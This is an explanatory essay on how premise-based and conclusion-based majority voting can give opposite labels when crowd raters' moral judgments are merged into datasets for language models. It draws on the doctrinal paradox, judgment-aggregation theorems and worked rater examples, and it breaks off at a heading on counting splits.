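# Premise-based and conclusion-based aggregation of crowd moral annotations

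## Two ways to turn many moral judgments into one label

Premise-based and conclusion-based aggregation are two ways to combine several people's yes-or-no judgments into one group judgment. Under the premise-based method, the group votes on the reasons and then works out the answer from the results. Under the conclusion-based method, each person works out an answer and the group votes on the answers. The two methods can give different results for the same set of opinions, even when everyone reasons correctly. Legal theorists first studied this problem in courts with several judges. It also arises in datasets of moral judgments, whose creators have to turn several people's opinions of a case into a single label. The choice of method can decide whether the dataset labels an act as wrong.

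### How a crowd labels a case

Developers use such datasets to train and test language models. Dataset builders gather short descriptions of actions and ask several raters to judge each one. Raters may be experts or laypeople, and many work through online job platforms. One rater per case would be cheaper, but a single person may misread a case or hold an unusual view of it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) picked 500 items from ETHICS, an older benchmark of moral judgments, and had three people from a pool of five judge each item. For the hundred items on commonsense morality, the raters said whether an action was morally wrong. Anyone who answered yes also ticked one or more of ten principles behind that answer, such as harm, truthfulness or respect.

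The three answers then have to be combined into one label. The more common approach, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), is a hard label, which records one answer per case, usually the one that most raters gave. *Perspectives in Play* (2025), a paper on language classifiers, also names majority voting as the most common technique. With three raters and two possible answers, this means keeping whichever answer at least two of them chose. Some teams give more weight to raters they consider reliable. Others keep a soft label, which preserves the split (two-thirds "wrong", one-third "not wrong"). Chatbot developers also have to combine answers when raters compare two replies to a prompt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them keep only the majority winner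 and treat the rest as noise.

Majority voting reduces the effect of individual coders' quirks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed more closely with the majority label of three human coders than with individual coders. The difference averaged 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Closer agreement doesn't prove that the labels are better, though, because a vote can override a defensible minority reading.

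Aggregation also requires choosing what to vote on. The raters whom Machidon and colleagues recruited mostly agreed on the final labels, with agreement of 0.881 out of 1. They agreed much less on the principles behind them. On the commonsense items, the principles that two raters both ticked made up only 0.420 of those that either ticked. The figures measure different things, and the first covers all five kinds of item in the set, so the gap between them is only approximate. Still, raters who reached the same verdict often seem to have relied on different principles, which a dataset that keeps only verdicts does not record.

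### Features, verdicts and the rule between them

A feature, which logicians would call a premise, is a yes-or-no question about a case whose answer bears on the moral judgment. Examples are whether the act hurt someone, whether that person agreed to it, and whether it broke a promise. The verdict, or conclusion, is the overall judgment, such as "wrong" or "not wrong". A connection rule specifies which combinations of features make the verdict true. List's *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* uses the term for a piece of contract law: a defendant is liable (R) if and only if he did a certain thing (P) and had a contractual duty not to do it (Q), or R ↔ (P ∧ Q) in symbols. Other connection rules are possible, but joining two features with "and" is enough to show the difficulty.

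The premise-based procedure takes a majority vote on each feature and then applies the connection rule to the majority answers. Any verdicts the raters also gave have no effect on the label. In the conclusion-based procedure, each rater applies the rule privately, and a majority vote on the resulting verdicts determines the label. The raters' opinions about the features affect the label only through these verdicts.

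In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz give a university example with the same structure. A dean must decide whether a lecturer deserves tenure, which requires both good teaching and good research. The dean can ask each colleague for a single vote, which should be yes only if the colleague thinks the candidate is good enough at both. Or the dean can hold separate votes on teaching and research, and grant tenure if both pass. Bovens and Rabinowicz remark that many administrators have noticed in practice that the two procedures are not the same.

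A labeling team can adopt the conclusion-based procedure without deciding to, and may never notice. If the team asks raters only "Is this wrong?" and keeps the majority answer, each rater weighs the features privately and the team aggregates only their conclusions.

### One case, three raters

Suppose an act is wrong if and only if it caused harm and the person harmed had not consented. In symbols, this rule is W ↔ (H ∧ N), where H is "the act caused harm", N is "consent was missing" and W is "the act was wrong". In the example case, a woman reads her flatmate's poems aloud at a party after finding the notebook open on the kitchen table.

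Rater 1 thinks that the reading humiliated the flatmate and that she never agreed to it. Rater 2 agrees about the humiliation but takes a notebook left open in a shared kitchen as permission. Rater 3 doesn't take it as permission, but sees no harm because the guests liked the poems. All three accept the rule and apply it correctly.

| | Did the act cause harm? (H) | Was consent missing? (N) | Verdict under the rule |
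|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | wrong |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | not wrong |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | not wrong |
| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | not wrong, 2 to 1 |

Under the premise-based procedure, harm and missing consent each pass by two votes to one, so the act is wrong under the rule. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the label is "not wrong" because two of the three verdicts are "not wrong". A split case is one where the two procedures give opposite labels.

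List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, trace the clash to who is in each majority. Raters 1 and 2 form the majority on harm, while raters 1 and 3 form the majority on consent. Only rater 1 belongs to both, and one rater out of three is too few to decide the verdict.

Raters can disagree without producing a split case. If rater 3 agreed with rater 2 that there was both harm and permission, the verdicts would still be one "wrong" and two "not wrong". But missing consent would now fail by two votes to one, so the premise-based label would be "not wrong" and the two procedures would agree. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not tell this case from the one in the table.

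### Why not vote on everything?

The bottom row of the table gives the majority answer to each of the three questions. For the poems, these answers are H, N and not-W, but every rater accepts the rule that W must hold if H and N both do. If a team published these answers alongside the rule, the record would be logically inconsistent, as List shows, because its parts cannot all be true together. No rater holds this combination of views, which results entirely from taking the majority on each question separately.

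Soft labels would make the tension easier to see but would not remove it. They would put "wrong" at one-third and each of the two features at two-thirds, and anyone who needed a yes or a no would still have to choose whether to base it on the figure for "wrong" or on the figures for the features.

The premise-based procedure gets out of this by dropping the vote on the verdict, and the conclusion-based procedure by dropping the votes on the features. List and Pettit also mention a less obvious option, keeping the majority's verdict and overturning the majority on one of the features. For the poems, this would mean declaring either that the reading did no harm or that the flatmate had consented. Both features passed by two votes to one, so the margins can't be used to choose which one to overturn.

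One argument for the premise-based procedure is that it provides reasons for the result. As Bovens and Rabinowicz recount, Pettit defended it because people can challenge a public decision more easily when they can see and dispute its premises. Similarly, if a dataset lists the reading as wrong because it did harm and lacked consent, a critic knows which two claims to check. The conclusion-based label has no such backing, because the two "not wrong" verdicts rest on opposite grounds, permission for rater 2 and harmlessness for rater 3, and a majority of the raters rejects each of them.

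However, the premise-based label can be one that most raters, or even all of them, would reject. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects only one of these conditions, but each rejects a different one, so all three vote against the sacrifice. Yet each condition has two votes in its favor, so under the premise-based procedure the group gives up the money. This result is hard to accept for anyone who thinks a moral label should record what people think of the act.

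### From courts to a theorem

The table with the poems has the same structure as an old legal example. In 1986 and 1993, the legal theorists Kornhauser and Sager drew attention to courts in which several judges decide a case together. In the standard version, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds no contract but conduct that would have breached one, and a third finds both. The court holds the defendant liable if the judges vote on each issue, but not if they vote directly on the outcome. Scholars named this the doctrinal paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* mentions similar earlier work by Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. According to Slavkovik's *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016), much of the legal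 literature is about when judges should decide from their opinions on the reasons and when directly from their verdicts.

In 2001 Pettit argued that the same problem can arise in any group that tries to form a common view on the basis of reasons, not just in law, and he called the general problem the discursive dilemma. Many writers use "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" interchangeably, but Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, insists that they are two problems. The table shows both. The doctrinal paradox is that the two procedures give the poems opposite labels, and the discursive dilemma is that majority votes on all the questions contradict each other. A team that never votes on every question will never publish a contradiction, but its labels on split cases still depend on the procedure it uses.

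List and Pettit then proved that the contradiction extends beyond majority voting. Their proof covers any method of merging people's answers that accepts every possible mix of individually consistent opinions (universal domain), treats all people alike (anonymity), and settles every question by the same standard, using only the answers to that question (systematicity). If the questions include two features and their conjunction, no such method can guarantee a collective record that is complete and consistent and contains everything it logically implies.

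The premise-based procedure has to give up systematicity because it settles the features by vote and then deduces the verdict from them. The conclusion-based procedure leaves the group with no view on the features, so it has to give up completeness.

Replacing yes-or-no questions with numerical ratings does not help much. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) prove a related impossibility, under somewhat different conditions, that also covers questions with many possible answers. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which must be the product of the other two. Each expert's estimates are consistent, but the medians are not. The median estimates of the first two imply a total of 2,756 billion euros, and the median estimate of the total is 2,900 billion.

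### Why trust a majority at all?

The usual argument that a majority vote finds the right answer goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a single yes-or-no question. An odd number n of people answer it, each has the same probability p of being right, with p above one half, and whether one person is right does not depend on whether the others are. List calls p the person's competence. The probability that the majority is right is then

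$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The product at the end is the probability that k particular people are right and the other n − k are wrong. The binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose those k people, and the sum runs from a bare majority to all n people.

If three raters are each independently right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. So the majority is right with probability 0.648, a modest improvement on one rater. This probability rises toward 1 as more raters are added. The effect reverses when raters are more often wrong than right. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority of three is right with probability only 0.352.

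Raters can violate the jury theorem's independence condition without ever speaking to each other. The same misleading description can lead them all to the same mistake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) adds noise and heat as other shared influences. The theorem does not favor either procedure, since it can be applied to the vote on each feature or to the vote on the verdict, provided that the raters are competent at the question they answer.

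Condorcet's argument also assumes that the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. This assumption is contentious for moral verdicts, and Machidon and colleagues avoid the issue by treating their majority label as a practical point of comparison, not as moral truth. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that in some settings the right decision is just whatever a legitimate procedure produces. But they point out that people who lose a vote often accept that it was fair and still think the majority got it wrong.

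## Stating the rule that links features to verdicts

The three raters who judged the poems all accepted the same rule. A team using the premise-based procedure on real cases has to write such a rule itself, because majority answers on harm and consent don't determine a verdict without one. The conclusion-based procedure needs no written rule, since each rater applies their own or judges without one.

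A connection rule must give a verdict for every combination of feature answers. Two yes-or-no features have four combinations, and m features have 2^m. Each combination could receive either verdict, so there are 16 possible rules for two features and 256 for three. Most of these make no moral sense, and a team will usually want one of a few simple forms.

### All, any, or enough

Under the rule for the poems, W ↔ (H ∧ N), an act is wrong only if every feature on the list is present. This form suits acts that are wrong because of a combination of features. For example, a dentist who hurts a patient does nothing wrong if the patient agreed to the treatment.

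Other acts can be wrong for any one of several reasons. Let D be "the act deceived someone" and B "the act broke a promise". Under the rule W ↔ (D ∨ B), where ∨ means "or", either feature is enough to make an act wrong. A man who promised to feed his neighbor's cat and didn't bother has acted wrongly, even though he deceived nobody.

An "any one suffices" rule for one verdict is also an "all required" rule for the opposite verdict. Under the rule about deception and promises, for example, an act is "not wrong" only if it involved no deception and no broken promise. Bovens and Rabinowicz use this fact to extend their results from "and" to "or". Miyashita shows in *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* that when the two methods disagree, the premise-based label is always "wrong" if all features are required and always "not wrong" if any one suffices.

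A weighted sum lets features count to different degrees, and lets some count in an act's favor. Each feature gets a weight w, and x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The act is wrong if the total reaches a threshold t:

$$W \leftrightarrow w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_mx_m \ge t$$

Suppose harm weighs 3, deception 2, a broken promise 2 and preventing a serious injury −4, with a threshold of 3. A harmless white lie scores 2 and is not wrong. A lie that also breaks a promise scores 4 and is wrong. A woman has promised to tell her brother-in-law where his wife is staying, but he turns up drunk with a knife and she lies to him. Her score is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so she did nothing wrong.

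If every weight is 1, a threshold of m gives the "all required" rule and a threshold of 1 gives "any one suffices". Thresholds in between give rules such as "any two of these three". Choosing the weights and threshold is a moral decision, because lowering the threshold in the example from 3 to 2 would make every white lie wrong. A team can set these values by hand or estimate them from raters' verdicts, but if it estimates them, the verdicts influence the result again. The procedure uses only the majority answer for each feature, so a feature that passes by a single vote gets its full weight.

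### Rules that leave cases open

Many moral rules people state hold in only one direction. "If an act harms someone without their consent, it is wrong" gives a verdict for only one of the four combinations of harm and consent. A malicious lie that hurts nobody, for example, might still be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two premises of the courts' contract rule are necessary and sufficient for liability, so that rule gives a verdict for all four combinations of its premises.

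Cariani (2013), in *Aggregating with Reason(s)*, states the general requirement that every combination of answers on the premises must settle the conclusion, given the background knowledge everyone shares. He thinks this limits the standard theory to rather artificial cases. Miyashita's theorems cover only problems that meet this requirement, and he admits that some real problems don't. For example, a person who accepts "if A, then B" but rejects A can judge B either way.

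The quickest repair is to add "and only if". Every combination that the original rule left open then becomes "not wrong" by default, including the malicious lie. The team could instead add features, such as whether the agent meant to hurt someone, until it is willing to assign a verdict to every combination. Or it could apply the rule to the combinations it covers and take a direct vote on the verdict for the rest, which mixes the two procedures and should appear in the dataset's documentation.

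Rater-level data can reveal that the rule is missing a feature. If a rater gives the same feature answers for two cases but calls only one of them wrong, something outside the list of features probably affected the verdict. One such pair may be a slip, but if many raters split the same two cases in the same way, the list is more likely to be missing a feature.

Features can also overlap too much. Cariani describes the standard approach as using logically independent premises. Suppose a team added "Did the reading harm her without her consent?" to the feature list for the poems. The majority answers would then be yes to harm, yes to missing consent and no to the two together, so they would contradict each other before anyone reached a verdict. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, note that the premise-based procedure can be set up to guarantee complete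 and consistent results, but the guarantee would not hold with a feature list like this one.

A different mistake is to include a feature question that restates the verdict. Most people could answer "Was the act unjustified?" only by deciding whether the act was wrong. "Was it a betrayal?" is harder to classify. Some raters will conclude that the act was wrong because it was a betrayal, and others will call it a betrayal because they already think it was wrong. Cariani argues that two people can hold the same opinions and still differ over which of those opinions are reasons for the others. A fixed list of premises and conclusions does not record this difference.

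### Raters who disagree about the rule

A man tells his sister that her first novel is brilliant, although he found it dull. Three raters agree that he deceived her and that it did her no harm. One rater thinks deception is wrong in itself and judges the act "wrong". The other two think deception is wrong only when it hurts someone, so they judge it "not wrong". If the team's rule is that either deception or harm is enough to make an act wrong, the premise-based label is "wrong", even though the raters agreed on both features and most of them judged the act "not wrong".

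If everyone uses the team's rule, raters who agree on every feature will also agree on the verdict. Unanimous features with divided verdicts therefore suggest that the raters are using different rules or looking at something not on the feature list. As Dietrich (2010) remarks in *The possibility of judgment aggregation on agendas with subjunctive implications*, a person can reject a reason or reject its status as a reason. Questions about features pick up only the first kind of disagreement.

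Michael K. Miller's *Judgment Aggregation and Subjective Decision-Making* (2008) models groups that, in Cariani's description, share one question to decide, while each member has opinions on the premises and a personal rule for getting from them to an answer. Beg and Syed's *An interactive fuzzy judgment aggregation model for consensus with partially undecided judges* (2019) adds that a member's rule may leave out premises the member considers irrelevant, though the member must still give an opinion on them.

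Miller proves that the discursive dilemma persists even when people reason in their own ways and there is no shared rule for the majority answers to break. Only a type of unanimity rule can guarantee that the group's decision fits its supporting reasons, and it does so for only a small class of reasoning methods. According to Cariani, the proof assumes that the group answers every question and settles each one separately. The two labeling procedures still avoid the contradiction by dropping one of those requirements, but a team that uses the premise-based procedure has to decide whose rule to apply.

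One option is to ask the raters which rule they use. Dietrich and List show how to make the rule one of the questions. In their example about a country's output, they add a variable c, which equals 1 if output is the product of the other two quantities and 2 if it is their sum. An expert's answers are consistent if they fit the rule that expert chose. The group can then treat c like any other question, for instance by adopting the most popular answer.

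The same device works for the novel. Suppose this time that one rater thinks the lie did harm because the sister will now spend her savings on publishing the book.

| | Did it cause harm? | Did it deceive? | What makes an act wrong? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | no | yes | either is enough | wrong |
| Rater 2 | yes | yes | both are needed | wrong |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | both are needed | not wrong |
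| Majority | no, 2 to 1 | yes, 3 to 0 | both are needed, 2 to 1 | wrong, 2 to 1 |

The majority's rule requires both features, but the majority finds deception and not harm, so the premise-based label is "not wrong". The conclusion-based label is "wrong". Only rater 3 is in the majority on both harm and the rule, so the rule now has the role that consent had for the poems. Voting on the rule is useful because it gives the team a rule with majority support, but it doesn't prevent split cases. It can also produce them in the opposite direction from the usual one for an "all required" rule.

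A case can involve several rules at once. In *The possibility of judgment aggregation for network agendas*, Dietrich imagines a company board that disagrees about future demand, what to do about it, and how these questions are connected. Majorities accept that demand for the old brand will fall, that falling demand calls for a new brand, and that the company should spend more on marketing if and only if demand will fall. But majorities also reject both the new brand and the extra marketing.

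Dietrich's remedy is to demand more votes for some claims than for others. Let n raters vote on a feature F, on the one-way rule "if F, then the act is wrong", and on the verdict. Write v_F, v_R and v_W for the number of votes that each needs in order to pass. The results can never contradict each other if and only if

$$v_W \le v_F + v_R - n$$

Suppose ten raters vote, and the feature and the rule each need eight votes to pass. If both pass, at least 8 + 8 − 10 = 6 raters accept both, and those six must also accept that the act is wrong. So a threshold of six for the verdict is safe. The guarantee weakens as the rule includes more features. If the rule is "if harm and no consent, then wrong", and each feature and the rule need eight votes, only four raters are certain to accept all three, so the threshold for "wrong" would have to drop to four.

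Dietrich's result depends on reading "if" in the ordinary way. A rater can then reject "if he deceived her, he acted wrongly" without believing that he deceived her. But in textbook logic, denying an if-statement means asserting its first half and denying its second. On that reading, the only thresholds that guarantee consistent collective judgments are absurd: every rater must accept the feature, while one rater is enough to accept the rule or the verdict.

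The method is neither premise-based nor conclusion-based, because the raters vote on everything. A drawback for a labeling team is that a rule fails if only seven of the ten raters accept it, which leaves no rule linking the features to the verdict.

### Does any fixed rule exist?

Moral particularists doubt that there is a rule to write down. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a feature that counts against one act may be irrelevant to another, or even count in its favor. Giving somebody pleasure usually counts in an act's favor, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. In one of Dancy's examples, having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to them, but it is no reason at all if it turns out that the friend stole the book from a library.

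This is a serious problem for weighted sums, where each weight has a fixed sign. Suppose two pupils, Ana and Ben, did equally good work, and a teacher acts wrongly if exactly one of them gets a prize. Ana's prize makes things worse if Ben has none and better if he has one. No choice of weights can reproduce this. Say the verdict is "wrong" when the sum reaches a threshold t. Giving no prizes is fine, so t must be above zero. Giving only one prize is wrong, so each weight must be at least t. The two weights then add up to at least 2t, which is above the threshold, so the rule incorrectly gives the verdict "wrong" when both pupils get prizes.

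A rule can also be a logical formula instead of a weighted sum. The rule W ↔ (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B), where ¬ means "not", gets all four combinations right. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make the general point in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can mention the circumstances in which a feature changes its force. A labeling rule does this with an exception. If G is "everyone involved had agreed to a game of bluff", the rule W ↔ (D ∧ ¬G) classifies deception as wrong except in games such as poker.

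A particularist will answer that exceptions have exceptions. Perhaps one of the players was a child, or had been told that the game was for matchsticks. Each addition to the rule handles the last counterexample, but there may always be another. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that there must be some pattern, since people learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new ones. That seems partly right, but people may be able to learn a pattern that nobody can write down.

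W. D. Ross defends an older view between the two in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He lists prima facie duties, among them to keep promises, to make up for past wrongs and not to injure others. For Ross, breaking a promise always counts against an act, though another duty may outweigh that. This conflicts with Dancy's later claim that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. But Ross gives no general ranking of the duties, and leaves the final verdict to judgment about the particular case. His view therefore supports asking raters about features, but not calculating the verdict from their answers.

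A labeling team only needs a rule that works for the cases in its batch, whereas Dancy denies that a rule could work for every possible act. A short rule with some exceptions may well be enough for a few hundred cases about salespeople who mislead customers. It probably won't be enough for everyday dilemmas of every sort, where the team will find more and more pairs of cases with the same features but opposite verdicts. The team can still use the conclusion-based procedure for those dilemmas, since a particularist has no objection to asking people whether an act was wrong.

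### How finely to divide the question

Even a rule that everyone accepts can give two different labels, depending on which claims the group votes on. Bovens and Rabinowicz consider a conclusion of the form (A ∨ B) ∧ (C ∨ D). Majorities reject each of A, B, C and D, but majorities accept "A or B" and "C or D". The group therefore has to reject the conclusion if it votes on the four single claims, but accept it if it votes on the two compound claims.

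Suppose members of a student club pour ice water over a newcomer. The act is wrong if it hurt him, through pain (A) or humiliation (B), and if he gave no valid consent, either because nobody asked him (C) or because the others pressured him into agreeing (D).

| | Pain (A) | Humiliation (B) | Nobody asked (C) | Pressure (D) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | no | yes | no | wrong |
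| Rater 2 | no | yes | no | no | not wrong |
| Rater 3 | no | no | no | yes | not wrong |
| Majority | no, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 | not wrong, 2 to 1 |

With four feature questions, no feature gets a majority, so the premise-based label is "not wrong". The raters' views are the same with two broader questions, but the label is "wrong", because raters 1 and 2 agree that the water hurt him and raters 1 and 3 agree that he gave no valid consent. The answers to these two questions follow the same pattern as in the poems example.

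The conclusion-based label is "not wrong" however the team divides the question. Here it matches the label from the four narrow questions, but only by coincidence. Suppose rater 2 had suspected pressure and rater 3 had not. The raters would still reject each detail by two votes to one, but two of the three verdicts would be "wrong". Bovens and Rabinowicz call the premise-based procedure unstable because its label can depend on how the question is divided, and they leave open how serious the problem is.

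The choice of questions at least leaves room for manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that logically equivalent lists of questions can lead to different group judgments. Miyashita notes that someone who has no say over the voting method may still be able to control the result by choosing what people vote on. A dataset designer could affect the result in this way without meaning to, by writing a more detailed questionnaire. The safest course is to fix the questions before seeing any answers and to ask the narrow ones. A team can work out each rater's view on harm from that rater's views on pain and humiliation, and so compute the label at both levels, but it can't recover the narrow answers from the broad ones.

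If the two labels differ, the team still has to pick one, and two examples from Cariani offer some guidance. In the first, you have invested equally in two companies. One stockbroker expects the first company to gain 10 percent and the second to stay flat, and another expects the reverse. Both predict an overall gain of 5 percent, but arguably they shouldn't jointly conclude this, because each rejects the other's grounds. In the second example, two people see a small figure in the distance. One thinks it is a boy and the other a girl, but both conclude from its size and speed that it is a child, so their disagreement about the details hardly matters.

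Cariani admits that one can resist the intuition about the stockbrokers. Still, the contrast suggests voting on the broader question when raters have reasons for their answer that don't depend on the disputed detail. Raters 1 and 2 may both have seen that the newcomer was miserable and differ only over what to call it, which favors a single question about harm. On consent, rater 1 thinks nobody asked the newcomer, while rater 3 thinks they asked and pressed him until he agreed. A majority for "no valid consent" would depend on combining these incompatible accounts of what happened.

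## How often the two procedures disagree, and in which direction

If split cases are rare, a labeling team can afford to ignore them. How rare they are depends on how the raters' answers combine. In the case of the poems, a rater can accept both harm and missing consent, only harm, only missing consent, or neither. Write n_HN for the number of raters who accept both, n_H for those who accept only harm, n_N for those who accept only missing consent, and n for the whole panel, which is odd. List shows that under the rule W ↔ (H ∧ N) the two procedures disagree if and only if

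$$n_{HN}+n_{H}>\frac{n}{2},\qquad n_{HN}+n_{N}>\frac{n}{2},\qquad n_{HN}<\frac{n}{2}$$

The first two inequalities mean that a majority of raters accept each feature, so the premise-based label is "wrong". The third means that fewer than half accept both, so the conclusion-based label is "not wrong".

### Calculated frequencies

To calculate how often this condition holds, List assumes that each rater falls into one of the four patterns with fixed probabilities, independently of the other raters. In the simplest case, all four patterns are equally likely, so three raters have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely combinations of answers. A split occurs only when one rater accepts both features, one accepts only harm and one accepts only missing consent. If nobody accepted both, each feature would need two supporters of its own, which would take four raters. Three raters can fill these roles in 3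 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so the probability of a split is 6/64, or 9.4 percent.

The disagreement rate rises to 21.6 percent with 11 raters and approaches 25 percent in larger panels. A majority accepts each feature half the time, so both features pass in a quarter of cases. On average only one rater in four accepts both, so a large panel almost never has a majority of "wrong" verdicts, and the two procedures disagree in nearly all of those cases.

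Small changes in the probabilities can lead to a very different limit. The table gives some of List's results, rounded to whole percentages.

| Accept both | Only harm | Only missing consent | Neither | Splits, 3 raters | 11 raters | 101 raters | 1,001 raters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% | 10% | 24% | 34% | 54% | 100% |
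| 24% | 27% | 25% | 24% | 10% | 21% | 24% | 19% | 0% |
| 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% | 12% | 36% | 58% | 74% | 100% |
| 51% | 20% | 20% | 9% | 12% | 34% | 42% | 26% | 0% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1% | 22% | 62% | over 99% | 100% | 100% |

The limits follow from the law of large numbers. As a panel grows, the share of raters in each pattern settles near its probability. A split becomes almost certain if those probabilities satisfy the three inequalities, with n/2 replaced by one half, and almost impossible if they reverse even one. In the third row, for example, only 49 percent of raters are expected to judge that consent is missing, so in a large panel that feature will almost certainly fall short of a majority.

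The limits matter less for most labeling teams, which use far fewer than 1,001 raters. The rows for 49 and 51 percent have opposite limits, but with 11 raters they differ by only two points. For three raters, the probability of a split is six times the product of the first three probabilities in the row. It can't exceed 2/9, or 22 percent, under List's assumptions, and it is much lower in clear cases. If nine raters in ten accept both features and the rest divide evenly between accepting only one or only the other, the probability is 6 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 1.4 percent. The rate for a whole dataset is the average over its cases, so a team should expect more splits if it collects harder cases.

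List's theorems leave out borderline probabilities, such as those in the first row of the table. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, cover these, along with any number of features, any connection rule, and raters with different tendencies. They assume that every pattern of answers has at least some minimum probability and that the random part of each rater's answers is independent. As the panel grows, the probability of a split can then be zero, shrink exponentially, shrink in proportion to 1/√n, or stay above some fixed level. With two required features and four equally likely patterns, it stays above a fixed level, so adding raters will not eliminate splits. In another of their examples, where between 64 and 70 percent of raters are expected to accept both features, it shrinks exponentially.

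### More features and linked answers

Suppose an act is wrong only if all of m features are present, and each rater accepts each feature with probability a, independently of the others. Write M(x) for the probability that a majority says yes when each rater says yes with probability x. All m features pass with probability M(a)^m, and a majority accepts every feature with probability M(a^m). The second event can't happen without the first, so

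$$P(\text{split})=M(a)^m-M(a^m)$$

With three raters and a = 0.8, the disagreement rate is 9.8 percent for two features, 20.1 percent for three, 27.9 percent for four and 32.6 percent for five. The rate rises because each rater is less likely to accept every feature on a longer list, while each feature still passes easily on its own. When features often fail, adding one can lower the rate. With a = 0.5, moving from two features to three lowers it from 9.4 to 8.2 percent, because all three seldom pass together.

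List shows a related result for large panels. If all k features are actually present, and each rater's competence on each feature is above one half but below the kth root of one half, the probability of a split approaches 1 as the panel grows. The upper bound is about 0.71 for two features, 0.79 for three and 0.93 for ten. If competence is above that bound, the probability of a split approaches 0. It also approaches 0 if at least one feature is absent and competence is above one half.

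These calculations assume that each rater's answers on the two features are independent. But a rater who is angry on the flatmate's behalf may be quicker to see both harm and missing consent. Suppose 40 percent of raters accept both features, 40 percent accept neither, 10 percent accept only the first and 10 percent accept only the second. Half the raters still accept each feature, but the probability of a split among three raters falls from 9.4 to 2.4 percent. If every rater who accepts one feature also accepts the other, as in List's limiting case, there are no splits. If raters who accept one feature are less likely to accept the other, splits can become slightly more common. The probability is 11 percent when 15 percent of raters accept both features, 15 percent accept neither and 35 percent accept each one alone.

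### Which procedure gives the harsher label

Under an "all required" rule, the premise-based procedure labels an act "wrong" whenever the conclusion-based procedure does. *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* proves this as follows. If most raters judge the act wrong, each of those raters accepts every feature, so every feature has majority support and passes. The poems show that the premise-based procedure can also label an act "wrong" when the conclusion-based procedure does not.

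If any one feature is enough to make an act wrong, the order reverses, and the procedures disagree only when the conclusion-based label is "wrong" and the premise-based label is "not wrong". For the premise-based label to be "wrong", a majority must agree that a particular feature is present, and everyone in that majority must then judge the act wrong. But most raters can judge an act wrong for different reasons, so that no single feature gets a majority.

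In the extreme case, every rater judges the act wrong, but each for a different reason. Suppose a man tells his mother that he should be able to drive her to a hospital appointment. On the day, he texts her that the car is making a strange noise, and she misses the appointment. Rater 1 thinks he invented the noise. Rater 2 believes him about the noise but takes his earlier words as a promise, which he could have kept by calling a taxi. Rater 3 sees neither a lie nor a promise, but thinks the delay in treatment harmed her.

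| | Did he lie? | Did he break a promise? | Did he cause harm? | Verdict if any one suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | no | no | wrong |
| Rater 2 | no | yes | no | wrong |
| Rater 3 | no | no | yes | wrong |
| Majority | no, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 | wrong, 3 to 0 |

When no feature gets a majority, the premise-based label is "not wrong", even if every rater judges the act wrong. Overturning a unanimous verdict like this takes at least three features. If there are only two, and each has the support of fewer than half the raters, at least one rater has no ground for calling the act wrong. If three raters answer three yes-or-no questions and every combination of answers is equally likely, the two procedures disagree in 42 of the 512 combinations, and six of those 42 overturn a unanimous verdict.

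Miyashita also proves a converse for rules in which an extra feature can never make a wrong act acceptable. Under majority voting with at least three raters, the premise-based label is always at least as harsh as the conclusion-based label only if the rule requires all of the features that matter, and always at least as lenient only if any one of them suffices. Other rules of this kind can produce disagreements in both directions. One example is the rule that an act is wrong if it has at least two of deception, a broken promise and harm. If one rater sees deception and a broken promise, another sees deception and harm, and a third sees none of the features, two of the three verdicts are "wrong". But only deception gets a majority, so the premise-based label is "not wrong". If instead one rater sees all three features, another sees only deception and a third sees only harm, two of the three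 verdicts are "not wrong". But deception and harm each get a majority, so the premise-based label is "wrong".

In a dataset with an "all required" or "any one suffices" rule, the disagreements all go in the same direction, so they never cancel out. If the premise-based procedure labels 230 of 1,000 cases "wrong" and the conclusion-based procedure labels 180 "wrong", they disagree on exactly 50 cases. The proportion of acts labeled "wrong" in a model's training data therefore depends on which procedure produced the labels. The direction of the difference doesn't show which labels are more often correct.

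### Counting splits in a dataset

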